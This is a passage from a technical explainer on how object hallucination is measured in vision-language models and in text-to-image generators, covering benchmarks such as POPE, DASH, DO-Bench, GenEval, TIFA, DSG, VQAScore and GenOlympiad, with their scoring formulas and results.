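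Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong answers, dropped the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 open models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth by average F1 across the three versions, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The smaller model had answered yes to 54% of the original questions and the larger one to 44%. Most of the wrong labels had marked absent objects as present, so the original scoring favored models that answer yes readily.

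The corrections matter more as models improve, because a larger share of the remaining "errors" comes from the labels. *SpecLook* (2026), a paper on choosing where a VLM should look, examined 234 POPE answers that its system gave after a single view of the image and that the original labels marked wrong. RePOPE's corrected labels make 137 of these answers right, and RePOPE drops another 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors.

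Small gains on the original POPE are hard to interpret because so few real errors are left, but they may still reflect actual improvement. On the adversarial version, SpecLook's lead over a competing method was 1.3 points with the original labels and 1.6 to 1.8 points with the corrected ones.

### Which absent objects does a model keep seeing?

POPE can't detect errors involving objects or kinds of image outside its collection. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searches for such errors automatically, using 380 kinds of object and ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images.

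For each object, a language model first writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. DASH can search with these descriptions directly, or it can turn them into images and adjust the images to fool a particular VLM. It does this by minimising

L = −log p(VLM says yes) − log(1 − p(detector finds the object))

The first term rewards images for which the VLM answers that the object is present. The second penalizes images in which a separate object detector finds the object, so the method can't succeed by drawing it.

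DASH then retrieves real images similar to each query and keeps those where the VLM answers yes but the detector doesn't find the object. It searches for more images like these to check that the error recurs, then groups the results into clusters. For three VLMs, it found more than 19,000 clusters containing about 950,000 images. Some of the errors are easy to understand, such as PaliGemma reporting a ptarmigan, a bird that lives on mountainsides, in pictures of empty mountainsides. It is harder to see why PaliGemma also reported leopards in pictures of beads, or why a LLaVA-NeXT model reported dams in cartoons of frogs.

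People checked 3,800 of the images that the automatic search found for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% of them, and another 7.8% were ambiguous. They also checked 137 supposed false positives of PaliGemma on POPE, a hand-labelled benchmark. The object was present in 25.5% of those, and another 22.6% were ambiguous, so a larger share of the automatic search's examples were clear hallucinations.

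Augustin and colleagues built a smaller benchmark, DASH-B, from images that fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL. It has 1,341 checked images that lack the object and a similar number that contain it. Three open models correctly answered no for 95–97% of the absent objects in POPE but only 41–60% of those in DASH-B. GPT-4o-mini did so for 77% in DASH-B. The results show that a model can score near the maximum on POPE and still make many repeatable errors, some of which other models share. They don't show how often the models err in ordinary use, because the images were chosen to be hard.

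Wording can also matter much more than LLaVA's results on POPE suggested. Averaged over eleven wordings, PaliGemma answered yes for 72% of the images that DASH had collected, but the rate was only 31% for "Is OBJ in the image?", which is close to the questions in its training data. A model may therefore do well on a benchmark partly because it was trained on similarly worded questions.

### Can a benchmark separate poor vision from misleading text?

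A wrong yes-or-no answer doesn't show why the model made the mistake. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to find the cause by changing the image and the text separately. They used GPT-Image-1.5 to create 124 scenes, each containing an unexpected object. They then made a copy of each scene without an object that normally belongs there. Each scene yields ten test questions.

To test the influence of text, researchers keep the picture fixed and add a statement that contradicts it. If the object is present, the statement becomes more certain in steps, from "I suspect there is no [object] in the image" through "I believe" to "I am certain". To test vision, they ask a neutral question and crop the picture, first to the object and its surroundings and then to the object alone. If the model answers "no" for a small object in the whole scene but "yes" for the crop, the difficulty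 was probably in finding the object.

The benchmark computes two scores. PerceptionAbility is 100 minus the average percentage of wrong "no" answers on the two crops. PriorRobust is 100 minus the average error rate as the misleading text gets stronger, calculated as the area under the error curve. For example, if a model's error rates at the four levels are 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, the area is (15 + 30 + 50)/3, or about 32%. The benchmark averages the areas for present and absent objects before subtracting from 100.

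| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 28.6 | 89.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3 | 81.1 | 61.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 72.8 | 87.9 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2 | 88.7 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 84.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5 | 92.7 | 91.5 |

The models differ much more in how they respond to misleading text than in how well they recognise a cropped object. InstructBLIP, a model from 2023, scores slightly higher than GPT-5.2 on PerceptionAbility. But the score covers only objects that are in the image, so a model could get 100 by always saying yes, which is the bias that MME and PhD were designed to remove. The result therefore doesn't establish that InstructBLIP recognises objects as well as GPT-5.2.

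PriorRobust also combines two tendencies in one score, although its name suggests only a reliance on prior expectations. Its misleading questions, which include statements like "I am certain there is no object in the image", test whether a model defers to the user. Its neutral questions about removed objects test whether a model adds what a scene usually contains, such as a bench in a park. The scenes are synthetic, although a check with 50 real photographs showed the same trends.

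### Does a model that answers well also describe faithfully?

To invent an object in a description, a VLM has to bring it up and then fail to reject it. A yes-or-no question already names the object, so it tests only the second step. A model that wrongly says yes to 2% of absent objects would make about 1.5 mistakes per image if asked about 77 of them, but its one-sentence caption might mention none. Another model might answer every question correctly and still mention absent cars at the end of a long paragraph, where the earlier words make cars likely.

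Missing objects also count differently in yes-or-no questions than in descriptions. Wrongly answering no when asked about a small cup is an error, but leaving the cup out of a description usually isn't.

Both kinds of disagreement appear in examples from Kaul and colleagues. LLaVA-1.5 described a man hanging clothes behind a car without mentioning a traffic light, but answered yes when asked if there was one. In the fruit-shop example, a model correctly answered that there were no apples or oranges, but included both in its description.

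Li and colleagues had found much better agreement between a model's answers and its captions. InstructBLIP answered no for 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. For MiniGPT-4, 5 of 1,445 did. But InstructBLIP's captions averaged about eight words, so they could mention few objects that might contradict its answers. Agreement also doesn't mean that the answers were right.

Across eleven models, Kaul and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.2 between POPE and their own score for free descriptions, and 0.4 for the version of POPE with all 80 objects. With so few models, a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one, so it is weak evidence that the two scores measure unrelated abilities.

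Their training experiment is more informative. They taught LLaVA-1.5 to list which objects were present or absent, with rough locations, before doing anything else. The precision of its descriptions, averaged over object categories, rose from 69.9% to 86.1%. Its F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1 to 86.7, so that score alone would not have shown the large improvement. POPE precision and recall did change, but precision rose by about eight points and recall fell by seven, which nearly cancelled out in F1.

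More recent comparisons mostly concern what descriptions leave out. In *What Is a Good Caption?*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025) say a model "knows but cannot tell" a detail if it answers a direct question about it correctly but omits it from its caption or gets it wrong there. Seven large models had similar accuracy on the questions, from 67% to 71%, but the share of correctly answered details that their captions omitted or got wrong ranged from 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 43% for Qwen2-VL-72B. Omissions account for much of this. For example, GPT-4o gave a number for the relevant objects in only 45% of its image captions, but the number was right in 67% of those cases.

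*CaptionQA* (2025) compares how well models answer multiple-choice questions from an image and from their own captions of it. The gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller LLaVA-OneVision-7B was 1.1 points when they used the image and 17.2 points when they used their captions. Captions could lower a model's score by omitting details or by getting them wrong, so this isn't a measure of hallucination either. But it shows that a model's accuracy on questions about an image is a poor guide to how useful its descriptions will be.

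### Have current models saturated these tests?

Models can answer most simple yes-or-no questions about everyday photographs correctly. Many of the open models that Neuhaus and Hein tested in 2025 were right on more than 90% of questions about objects in the image and more than 90% of questions about absent objects. With the corrected labels, 98.0% of *SpecLook*'s single-view answers on POPE were right.

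AMBER, the 2023 benchmark with a score for coverage, also has 14,216 yes-or-no questions about the objects in 1,004 images and their attributes, positions and counts. The questions about whether an object exists are now too easy to separate good models. Even PaliGemma, which has 3 billion parameters, got 93.2% of them right before special training and 95.4% after training on DASH images.

HallusionBench (Guan et al., 2024) uses edited images and visual illusions to test whether a model answers from the image or from what it learned in training. *SABRE*, an August 2026 paper on generating difficult tests automatically, reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 81.6% on HallusionBench, which leaves some room for improvement, and 82.3% on PhD's images that defy common sense, such as a car with square wheels.

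Frontier models differ widely on images that contradict common sense. In *CDH-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 93.3% of yes-or-no questions correctly when the image fitted common sense, but only 63.7% when it didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87.7% and 90.3%, but its score on the images that contradict common sense fell to 81.7% when the questions were multiple-choice.

Questions about several images at once are also harder to answer. In the *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), accuracy was 64.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.1% for GPT-5, while the average over 29 models was 36.1%.

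The lowest score is Gemini 3.5 Flash's 22.3% on *SABRE*'s own test of 600 generated images. That score isn't directly comparable with the others, because the test's developers designed it to expose weaknesses and mixed yes-or-no questions with counting, multiple-choice and open questions, on which guessing would score much less than 50%. But the same model scored 70.3% on ViLP, an older test in which models identify things without being given any options, so the change of question format probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

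## How is a generated image checked against its prompt?

A benchmark for VLMs can use the same photographs for years because people only have to label each one once. An image generator produces a new picture for every prompt, and a different one each time it starts from different noise, so its pictures have no existing labels. The prompt specifies what a picture should contain, but someone still has to check the picture against it. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) needed 23,226 human judgements to evaluate eight generators on 553 prompts. Most benchmarks therefore use AI models to check the pictures, and they differ mainly in the task they give those models.

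It works better to start from the prompt and check the picture against it than to have a VLM caption the picture and compare the caption with the prompt. *TIFA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a caption can ignore important parts of a picture. A caption can acceptably leave out a bench, but the comparison would then make a correct picture look as if the bench were missing. In the paper's experiments, caption-based scores had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with people's ratings.

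Suppose the prompt is "two red cups on a wooden table" and the generator draws a wooden table with nothing on it. The prompt makes six claims: there are cups, there are two of them, they are red, there is a table, it is wooden, and the cups are on it. The picture satisfies only two of the six, that there is a table and that it is wooden. A good method should give the picture a low score and identify the missing cups as the problem.

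### How similar are the picture and the prompt?

CLIPScore compares the whole prompt with the whole picture. CLIP has a text encoder and an image encoder, and its training gives matching texts and images similar vectors. CLIPScore encodes the prompt as a vector t and the picture as a vector v, then computes the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(v, t) = (v · t) / (‖v‖ ‖t‖)

CLIPScore began in 2021 as a measure for image captions. It is based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text. Researchers could use it unchanged for generated images, because the similarity is the same whether the text or the image came first.

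CLIPScore's main weakness is that it represents a sentence as a single vector, which keeps little of the sentence's structure. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues) reports that CLIP confuses "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". The paper also tests CLIPScore on Winoground, where each item has two pictures and two texts, and a method passes if it matches them correctly in both directions. CLIPScore passed 7.8% of the items, compared with 16.7% for random guessing and 85.5% for people.

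The score is also hard to interpret. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) notes that a CLIPScore of 0.3 is rather low for a realistic image but high for pixel art. For the bare table, a user couldn't tell from the single number CLIPScore would produce whether the cups were missing, blue or on the floor.

### What can an object detector verify?

An object detector can report which objects it finds in an image and where. VISOR, an early detector-based method, tests only relative position. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) describes VISOR as covering every combination of two objects and a spatial relation. An image counts as correct only if both objects are present and in the right arrangement.

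Their own benchmark, GenEval, has 553 prompts for six tasks: one object, two objects, two to four copies of an object, an object of a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects with different colours. The prompts follow templates such as "a photo of a [colour] [object]", and the objects are the 80 from MS-COCO. GenEval scores a picture as follows:

1. A detector trained on MS-COCO outlines the objects in the picture. GenEval accepts detections with a confidence above 0.3, or above 0.9 for counting, because the detector otherwise reports too many copies.
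2. For counting tasks, GenEval compares the number of detections with the number in the prompt.
3. For positions, it compares the centres of the two objects and requires a minimum distance between them.
4. For colours, it cuts out the object, puts it on a grey background, and has CLIP choose the best match from a list of colours.
5. The picture scores 1 if everything is right and 0 otherwise. GenEval averages these scores for each task, then averages the six tasks.

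This procedure would find a table and no cups in the image of the bare table, which usefully explains the failure. But it can't check for wood, and the only positions it can check are above, below, left and right.

In 2023, GenEval's results matched human annotators' judgments on 83% of 1,200 images, while the annotators agreed with each other on 88%. CLIPScore reached 80% with the best pass mark chosen for each task, so GenEval led by only three points overall, but by 22 points on counting. GenEval's mistakes were predictable, as its detector merged overlapping objects of the same type and had trouble with clip art, and holes in an object could cause errors in the colour check. Kamath and colleagues add that a correct picture of a suitcase under a table may fail because the objects' bounding boxes overlap too much.

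T2I-CompBench, also from 2023, checks different requirements with different tools. According to *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026), the newer version, T2I-CompBench++, checks colours, shapes and textures by asking a VQA model about them, and positions with an object detector. *Infinity and Beyond* (2025) lists the benchmark's other categories as counting, non-spatial relations, and complex prompts that combine several attributes.

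### How can a prompt become a list of questions?

TIFA replaces the detector with a VQA model, which can answer questions about weather, materials or actions as well as objects. The language model GPT-3 first extracts the elements of the prompt and writes two questions for each. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?". A second language model then answers the questions from the prompt alone, and TIFA drops any question on which the two models disagree. Finally, a VQA model answers the remaining questions from the picture. The score is the share of its answers that match the expected ones:

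TIFA = (number of answers that match) / (number of questions)

The TIFA benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. People checked 1,000 of the filtered questions and found seven unreasonable. TIFA's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore.

However, Cho and colleagues found that many of TIFA's questions overlap. "Is there a motorcycle?" and "what type of vehicle is this?" test the same thing, so a missing motorcycle lowers the score twice. They judged 65% of TIFA's questions on 30 prompts to be unique. A VQA model may also answer that there is no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue.

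Their method, Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG), addresses both problems. A language model breaks the prompt into the smallest claims that can be true or false, turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, and records which questions make sense only if another answer is yes. If the VQA model answers no to "Are there cups?", DSG skips every question that depends on the cups. The table shows the effect for the image of the bare table when the VQA model wrongly answers yes to "Are the cups red?".

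| Question | Depends on | Answers without rules | Answers with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there cups? | Nothing | No | No |
| Are there two cups? | Cups | No | Skipped |
| Are the cups red? | Cups | Yes (wrong) | Skipped |
| Is there a table? | Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Is the table wooden? | Table | Yes | Yes |
| Are the cups on the table? | Cups and table | No | Skipped |
| Score | | 3/6 | 2/6 |

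Skipped questions must count as failures for this to work. Excluding them from the total would give 2/3, which rewards the generator for leaving out things it might have drawn incorrectly.

The rules also give the first question about an object a large effect on the score. If the VQA model misses two small red cups that are in the picture, the picture loses four points out of six. Even when the model answers every question correctly, a picture loses one point if the two cups are blue and four if they are missing, so the penalty for omitting an object depends on how much detail the prompt gives about it. Additions, such as a vase on the table, still don't affect the score.

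DSG's questions were better than TIFA's, with 97.5% unique on the same 30 prompts, but VQA models often answered them incorrectly. The best model Cho and colleagues tried, PaLI, agreed with people on 73.8% of the questions. It did well on colours (83.6%), worse on counts (67.4%), and very badly on written text (13.7%), because it almost always answered yes when the picture contained any text. The same tendency distorts yes-or-no tests of VLMs, but here it raises the generator's score. PaLI's answers gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 an overall score of 80.5%, while people's answers gave it 59.1%. On prompts written by real users, the scores were 89.7% from PaLI and 46.9% from people. Some of those prompts ask for things like a "highly detailed" city, on which people also disagree with each other.

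### Is it better to ask one question about the whole prompt?

Lin and colleagues argue that splitting a prompt into questions can destroy its meaning. For a prompt in which someone talks angrily on the phone while another person sits happily, DSG produced questions such as "is the someone talking angrily?", which doesn't identify the person. Their method, VQAScore, puts the complete prompt into a single question and uses the probability that a VQA model assigns to the answer "Yes":

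VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no.")

Some VQA models answer yes too readily. On Winoground, LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 80% of the DSG questions for which the correct answer was no. Scoring images by the probability of yes helps because one image can still score lower than another when the model would answer yes for both.

When all three methods used the same VQA model, VQAScore passed 46.0% of the Winoground items, TIFA 16.0% and DSG 9.8%. These items are an extreme test, because the two texts in each pair are so similar that a method will fail if it loses almost any of their structure. Still, the results show that asking more questions isn't always better.

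However, a low VQAScore doesn't show which part of the prompt the image failed to match. The bare table would presumably get a low score, but so might a picture with two red cups on a metal table. The VQA model also has to check the whole prompt at once, which gets harder as prompts get longer.

Lin and colleagues also introduced GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts from graphic designers who use image generators in their work. It separates basic requirements, such as attributes and relations, from advanced ones, such as counting, comparison and negation. Qiao and colleagues report that the average score on basic requirements rises from 0.677 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.917 for Infinity-8B, while the negation score barely changes, from 0.492 to 0.491. Both the generator and the verifier may handle negation poorly because a prompt for an image with no cup still mentions a cup.

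### How far did GenEval drift from human judgement?

A verifier is fixed software, so as the pictures it judges change, its judgments can increasingly disagree with people's. Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. To measure it for GenEval, they had three annotators judge every picture from eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. The last column of the table is a calculation that isn't in their paper and is explained below.

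| Generator | GenEval score | Human score | Score expected from a judge that is right 83% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 66.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 67.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 65.2 |
| BAGEL | 78.8 | 87.7 | 74.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 78.0 |
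| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 78.4 |

GenEval's scores were within about three points of human scores for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Papers often report improvements of two or three points on GenEval, so an error this large can easily hide or reverse a real difference. For example, GenEval ranks BAGEL above Gemini, although people rank Gemini higher.

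Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to a change in what generated pictures look like, since the detector learned from MS-COCO photographs. But some of the gap would have appeared even if the detector had stayed as accurate as it was in 2023. Suppose it is right about 83% of both good and bad pictures, and a share h of the pictures is good. The expected score is then

0.83 × h + 0.17 × (1 − h)

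For a weak generator, the good pictures that fail and the bad pictures that pass roughly cancel out. A strong generator makes few bad pictures, so almost every checking mistake lowers its score. This alone would put scores 13 to 15 points below the human ones for BAGEL, Qwen-Image and Gemini. The actual gap is larger than expected for Gemini and FLUX.1-dev, which fits the explanation from Kamath and colleagues, but smaller for BAGEL and Qwen-Image. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that error rates are equal, so it can't settle how much each cause contributes to the drift.

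GenEval can no longer distinguish between good generators. In one study where a language model expanded the prompts first, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's pictures correct, while GenEval scored them at 82.1%. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on making generators follow complex prompts, used GPT-5.5 to recheck the 227 pictures from its own system that GenEval had rejected, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. This audit relied on another AI model and didn't recheck the pictures GenEval had accepted, but it also suggests that GenEval rejects many correct pictures.

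VQA models can drift too. Kamath and colleagues computed VQAScore with three versions of the VLM Qwen, released between August 2024 and September 2025. Each version was good at telling correct pictures from incorrect ones when the generator was older than it, and worse when the generator was newer. They measured this with AUROC, which doesn't depend on what proportion of the pictures are correct, so the result is better evidence than the gap in GenEval scores that verifiers are less accurate on unfamiliar pictures.

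### Why does GenEval 2 have two averages?

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten "atoms" (objects, attributes, counts or relations). "Two red cups on a wooden table" would have six. Only half of the benchmark's 40 objects come from MS-COCO, counts go up to seven, and the prompts combine atoms at random, as in "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo".

Its scoring method, Soft-TIFA, combines ideas from TIFA and VQAScore. A template turns each atom into a question, so no language model can forget one or ask it twice. A VQA model then gives the probability pₖ of the correct answer to each of the K questions. Soft-TIFA averages these in two ways:

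arithmetic mean = (p₁ + … + p_K) / K

geometric mean = (p₁ × … × p_K)^(1/K)

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the arithmetic mean is 0.73 and the geometric mean is 0.62. If the last one is 0.01, the means are 0.68 and 0.29. The arithmetic mean estimates the share of requirements the picture meets, and three good answers largely make up for a bad one. The geometric mean drops sharply when any single requirement clearly fails, so it is closer to a measure of whether the whole picture is right.

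The geometric mean differs from the share of fully correct pictures and, as *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) warns, from the share of requirements met. If the four answers in the first example were independent, the probability that all of them are right would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.15. On GenEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a geometric mean of 44.6, while people found everything correct in 31.0% of its pictures.

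Soft-TIFA doesn't skip dependent questions. If the VQA model gives the bare table 0.95 for each of the two claims about the table and 0.05 for each of the four about the cups, the arithmetic mean is 0.35 and the geometric mean is 0.13. If the model mistakenly gives 0.9 for "red" instead, the means rise to 0.49 and 0.22. The geometric mean stays low because the other three cup scores are still 0.05, but it is still raised by the error that DSG was designed to prevent.

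The two averages can differ widely. In *UniEvo-VL*, a September 2026 paper on self-improving models, the best version had an arithmetic mean of 79.3 and a geometric mean of 35.5 on the same pictures. Human judges found a similar contrast for Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, which got 85.3% of the atoms right but only 35.8% of the complete prompts. If it failed on each atom independently with the same probability, it would get about 38% of the prompts right. The number of requirements is therefore enough to explain most of the low score for complete prompts, without any special difficulty in combining them. However, some atoms are much harder than others. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right position only 60% of the time.

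On GenEval 2, the geometric mean distinguished correct from incorrect pictures slightly better than VQAScore and TIFA did, with an AUROC of 94.5 compared with 92.4 and 91.6, respectively. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, a November 2026 paper on training generators, has a second VLM answer the same questions, which can reveal an improvement that shows up in only one model's answers.

### Which method agrees best with people?

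How the methods rank depends on which pictures they are tested on. Marjit and colleagues compared fifteen methods, including their own, using pictures and human ratings from several benchmarks. The table gives some of the rank correlations.

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA | GenEval | T2I-Eval-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| VQAScore | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
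| GenEval | – | – | 0.48 | – |
| GenEval 2 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| DynEval-4B | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

CLIPScore ranks last on all four benchmarks. VQAScore and Soft-TIFA, the GenEval 2 method, each outperform the other on two of them, so Soft-TIFA's advantage on GenEval 2's own prompts doesn't extend to every other benchmark.

DynEval-4B is a small VLM that Marjit and colleagues trained to imitate the judgements of a much larger one, without human ratings. It generates its own questions about the prompt, then lists the objects in the picture and checks whether each is well drawn. Image quality makes up half the final score. That may be one reason the score agrees well with overall ratings, but it makes the score less suitable for measuring hallucination. A faithful picture with badly drawn hands could score lower than a beautiful one that leaves out something in the prompt.

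Correlations can also be much lower than these. *SANEval* (2026) reports correlations with human ratings of −0.03 for GenEval and −0.02 for T2I-CompBench++, which is almost no agreement, and 0.22 for its own method. The ratings came from only a few experts, and the result changed with how they were averaged, so the exact figures mean little, but they are another reason not to rely on the older detectors.

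### What does InfiHall-Bench add?

Older benchmarks can also fail because their prompts no longer show much difference between models. Qiao and colleagues tested three increasingly capable versions of Infinity, which scored 0.513, 0.520 and 0.524 on the complex prompts in T2I-CompBench and from 0.734 to 0.796 overall on GenAI-Bench. The researchers released InfiHall-Bench in November 2026 for this reason.

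It has 411 prompts that combine five skills:

- attribute binding, or giving each object its own colour, material or state;
- spatial relations;
- action relations, or having the right subject do the right thing to the right object;
- part consistency, such as a basket on the front of a bicycle;
- scene consistency, or whether everything forms the requested scene.

The prompts use familiar objects and avoid counting, negation and specialist knowledge, so a failure is more likely to come from drawing the image than from interpreting the request. A typical prompt describes a garage where a man is inflating a bicycle tyre and a toolbox stands open beneath the bench. On average, a prompt has about 20 words and tests four of the skills. The VLM Qwen3.7-Plus receives the picture, the prompt and the list of skills, and scores each skill and the whole picture from 0 to 10. The benchmark reports the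 averages on a 100-point scale.

The three Infinity models scored 50.8, 56.4 and 65.8 overall on InfiHall-Bench, so its prompts separate them better than older tests do. Older tests also showed a difference, with the spatial score on T2I-CompBench rising from 0.217 to 0.368. InfiHall-Bench mainly adds a way to see which requirement failed in a prompt that has many.

| Generator | Scene | Attributes | Parts | Actions | Positions | Overall |
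|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 87.7 | 68.9 | 55.4 | 40.8 | 33.0 | 47.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 93.8 | 86.6 | 75.6 | 61.9 | 53.3 | 64.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 92.9 | 90.4 | 75.7 | 66.9 | 54.1 | 67.1 |
| Infinity-8B | 96.1 | 88.9 | 76.6 | 64.5 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

The order of difficulty is the same for all four image generators. They can draw a convincing garage, but they are much less reliable at showing who is doing what, and where.

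The three Infinity models may be at a disadvantage against other generators on this benchmark, because the instructions for the language model that wrote the prompts named them and asked for prompts likely to make them fail. The benchmark has been used only on open models, and the best of those without extra training, FLUX.1-dev, dates from 2024, so the results don't show how the leading commercial systems perform.

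### What do the leading generators still get wrong?

For the most recent broad comparison, *GenOlympiad* (October 2026), Hu, Bell and Zheng collected 801 of the hardest prompts they could find whose results can still be checked by eye. One prompt is for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun.

Their verifier begins with easy questions, such as whether the picture shows dice at all, and gives a score of 0 if any answer is no. For most of the hard questions, a VLM then marks the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around each die or a line along the compass needle. It checks its marks and tries again if they are wrong. An ordinary program handles the remaining steps, such as counting the boxes and adding up the numbers. On 117 hard questions, the VLM agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it answered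 directly and 91.5% with this method. DSG's verifier was weak at counting and reading in 2023, and marking the evidence seems to reduce these weaknesses considerably.

The table gives strict scores, the percentage of pictures that meet every hard requirement. For the last column, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 generated the pictures.

| Requirement | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 5.0 Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, rewritten prompts |
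|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text with constraints | 41.5 | 19.0 | 30.4 | 62.2 |
| Results to be worked out, as with the dice | 38.1 | 20.8 | 6.5 | 55.8 |
| Scenes that defy common sense | 27.8 | 24.1 | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Symbols, such as circuits and sheet music | 25.6 | 18.9 | 20.5 | 30.4 |
| Consistency across the picture | 24.4 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 27.2 |
| Large numbers and exact measures | 17.1 | 10.4 | 13.2 | 24.3 |
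| Physical consistency | 13.1 | 13.8 | 8.1 | 25.0 |
| Space and perspective | 11.2 | 9.9 | 18.4 | 12.5 |
| World knowledge | 10.5 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 |
| Overall | 23.9 | 15.1 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

OpenAI has since introduced Images 2.6, so the GPT-Image figures may already be out of date. The scores are also a poor guide to ordinary requests, on which these generators rarely fail. They do show the generators' limits, which are changing quickly, given that the older GPT-Image-1.5 scored only 6.0 overall.

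The scores of weak generators may be somewhat too high because Hu and colleagues exclude pictures in which the VLM can't mark the evidence properly, instead of counting them as failures. These exclusions were more common for weaker generators (the rank correlation between failed marking and the strict score was −0.92), and pictures too jumbled to mark are probably incorrect.

Marjit and colleagues found similar weaknesses in 36 generators on less extreme prompts. Counting was among the hardest requirements, especially with several kinds of object. People and animals were harder than buildings, food and vehicles. Unusual sizes, camera viewpoints and written text were also difficult. Better generators had trouble with largely the same things as worse ones.

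The rewritten prompts help show whether a generator failed to work out what the picture should contain or failed to draw what it was told. When GPT-5.6 Sol did the reasoning first, GPT-Image-2.5's score on prompts that left the result to be worked out rose from 6.5 to 55.8. BAGEL likewise drew better after writing out its own reasoning. The exception was space and perspective, where rewriting lowered the strict score from 18.4 to 12.5 and barely changed a more lenient score that gives partial credit, so a clearer description of the layout wasn't enough to get it drawn correctly. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that writes a program to draw the picture, scored 40.5 overall, more than any of the image generators. An AI judge rated its pictures less attractive than GPT-Image-2.5's but about as attractive as Seedream's.

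## How is content the prompt did not ask for measured?

Questions drawn from a prompt can't reveal content the prompt did not ask for, because they cover only what it mentions. For "a dog, a ball and a cat", neither TIFA nor DSG would include a question about an added bench. InfiHall-Bench has the same limit by design, since Qiao and colleagues define hallucination as content that contradicts or omits a stated requirement.

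To find additions, a verifier has to list what is in the picture. It then has the harder task of separating intrusive content from things that merely complete the scene. Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attempted both steps in *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They used an object detector and a VQA model to turn each picture into a scene graph, a network of objects with their attributes and relations. A language model then used this graph to answer questions about the prompt, and the method also recorded objects that the prompt didn't mention.

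With GPT-4 as the language model, the method had an F1 of 0.81 for missing objects but 0.45 for extra ones. People also rated 12,000 pictures on a seven-point scale, where an object the prompt didn't mention lowered the score by one point, less than any other error. But the raters couldn't agree on which additions were disruptive. A generator asked for a table will usually add chairs or cutlery, and it isn't obvious when such additions become errors.

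### What if the prompt mentions something that shouldn't appear?

Prompts also mention things the user isn't asking to see, such as the tiger in "The coach is as fierce as a tiger". Huang and colleagues call such a thing the target, and they use "over-realization" to mean showing the target in a way the user didn't ask for. In November 2026 they released OverReal, a benchmark that measures over-realization with 698 prompts.

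The prompts were chosen using mental-spaces theory, from the linguist Gilles Fauconnier. The theory treats a sentence as describing a scene along with other "spaces", such as beliefs and comparisons. A generator should draw only the scene, but it may also draw things from the other spaces.

| Situation | Prompts | Example | A correct picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 200 | A bathroom with no horse in it | No horse |
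| Mental state | 75 | A woman at a station imagines a dead friend arriving | No friend, or one who is clearly imagined |
| Figurative comparison | 237 | A vest as green as a cucumber | A green vest and no cucumber, except in a stylised image |
| Hidden object or text | 186 | A closed cookie jar with gingerbread men inside | A closed jar |

Each picture receives one of four labels:

- Disruptive over-realization: the target appears and the picture stops making sense, as when the coach has a tiger's head.
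- Silent over-realization: the target slips in as a harmless detail, such as a tiger on the team's emblem.
- Integrated realization: the target appears in a form the prompt allows, such as a thought bubble.
- Withheld realization: the target is absent and the picture still fits the prompt.

The over-realization rate is the share of pictures with either of the first two labels.

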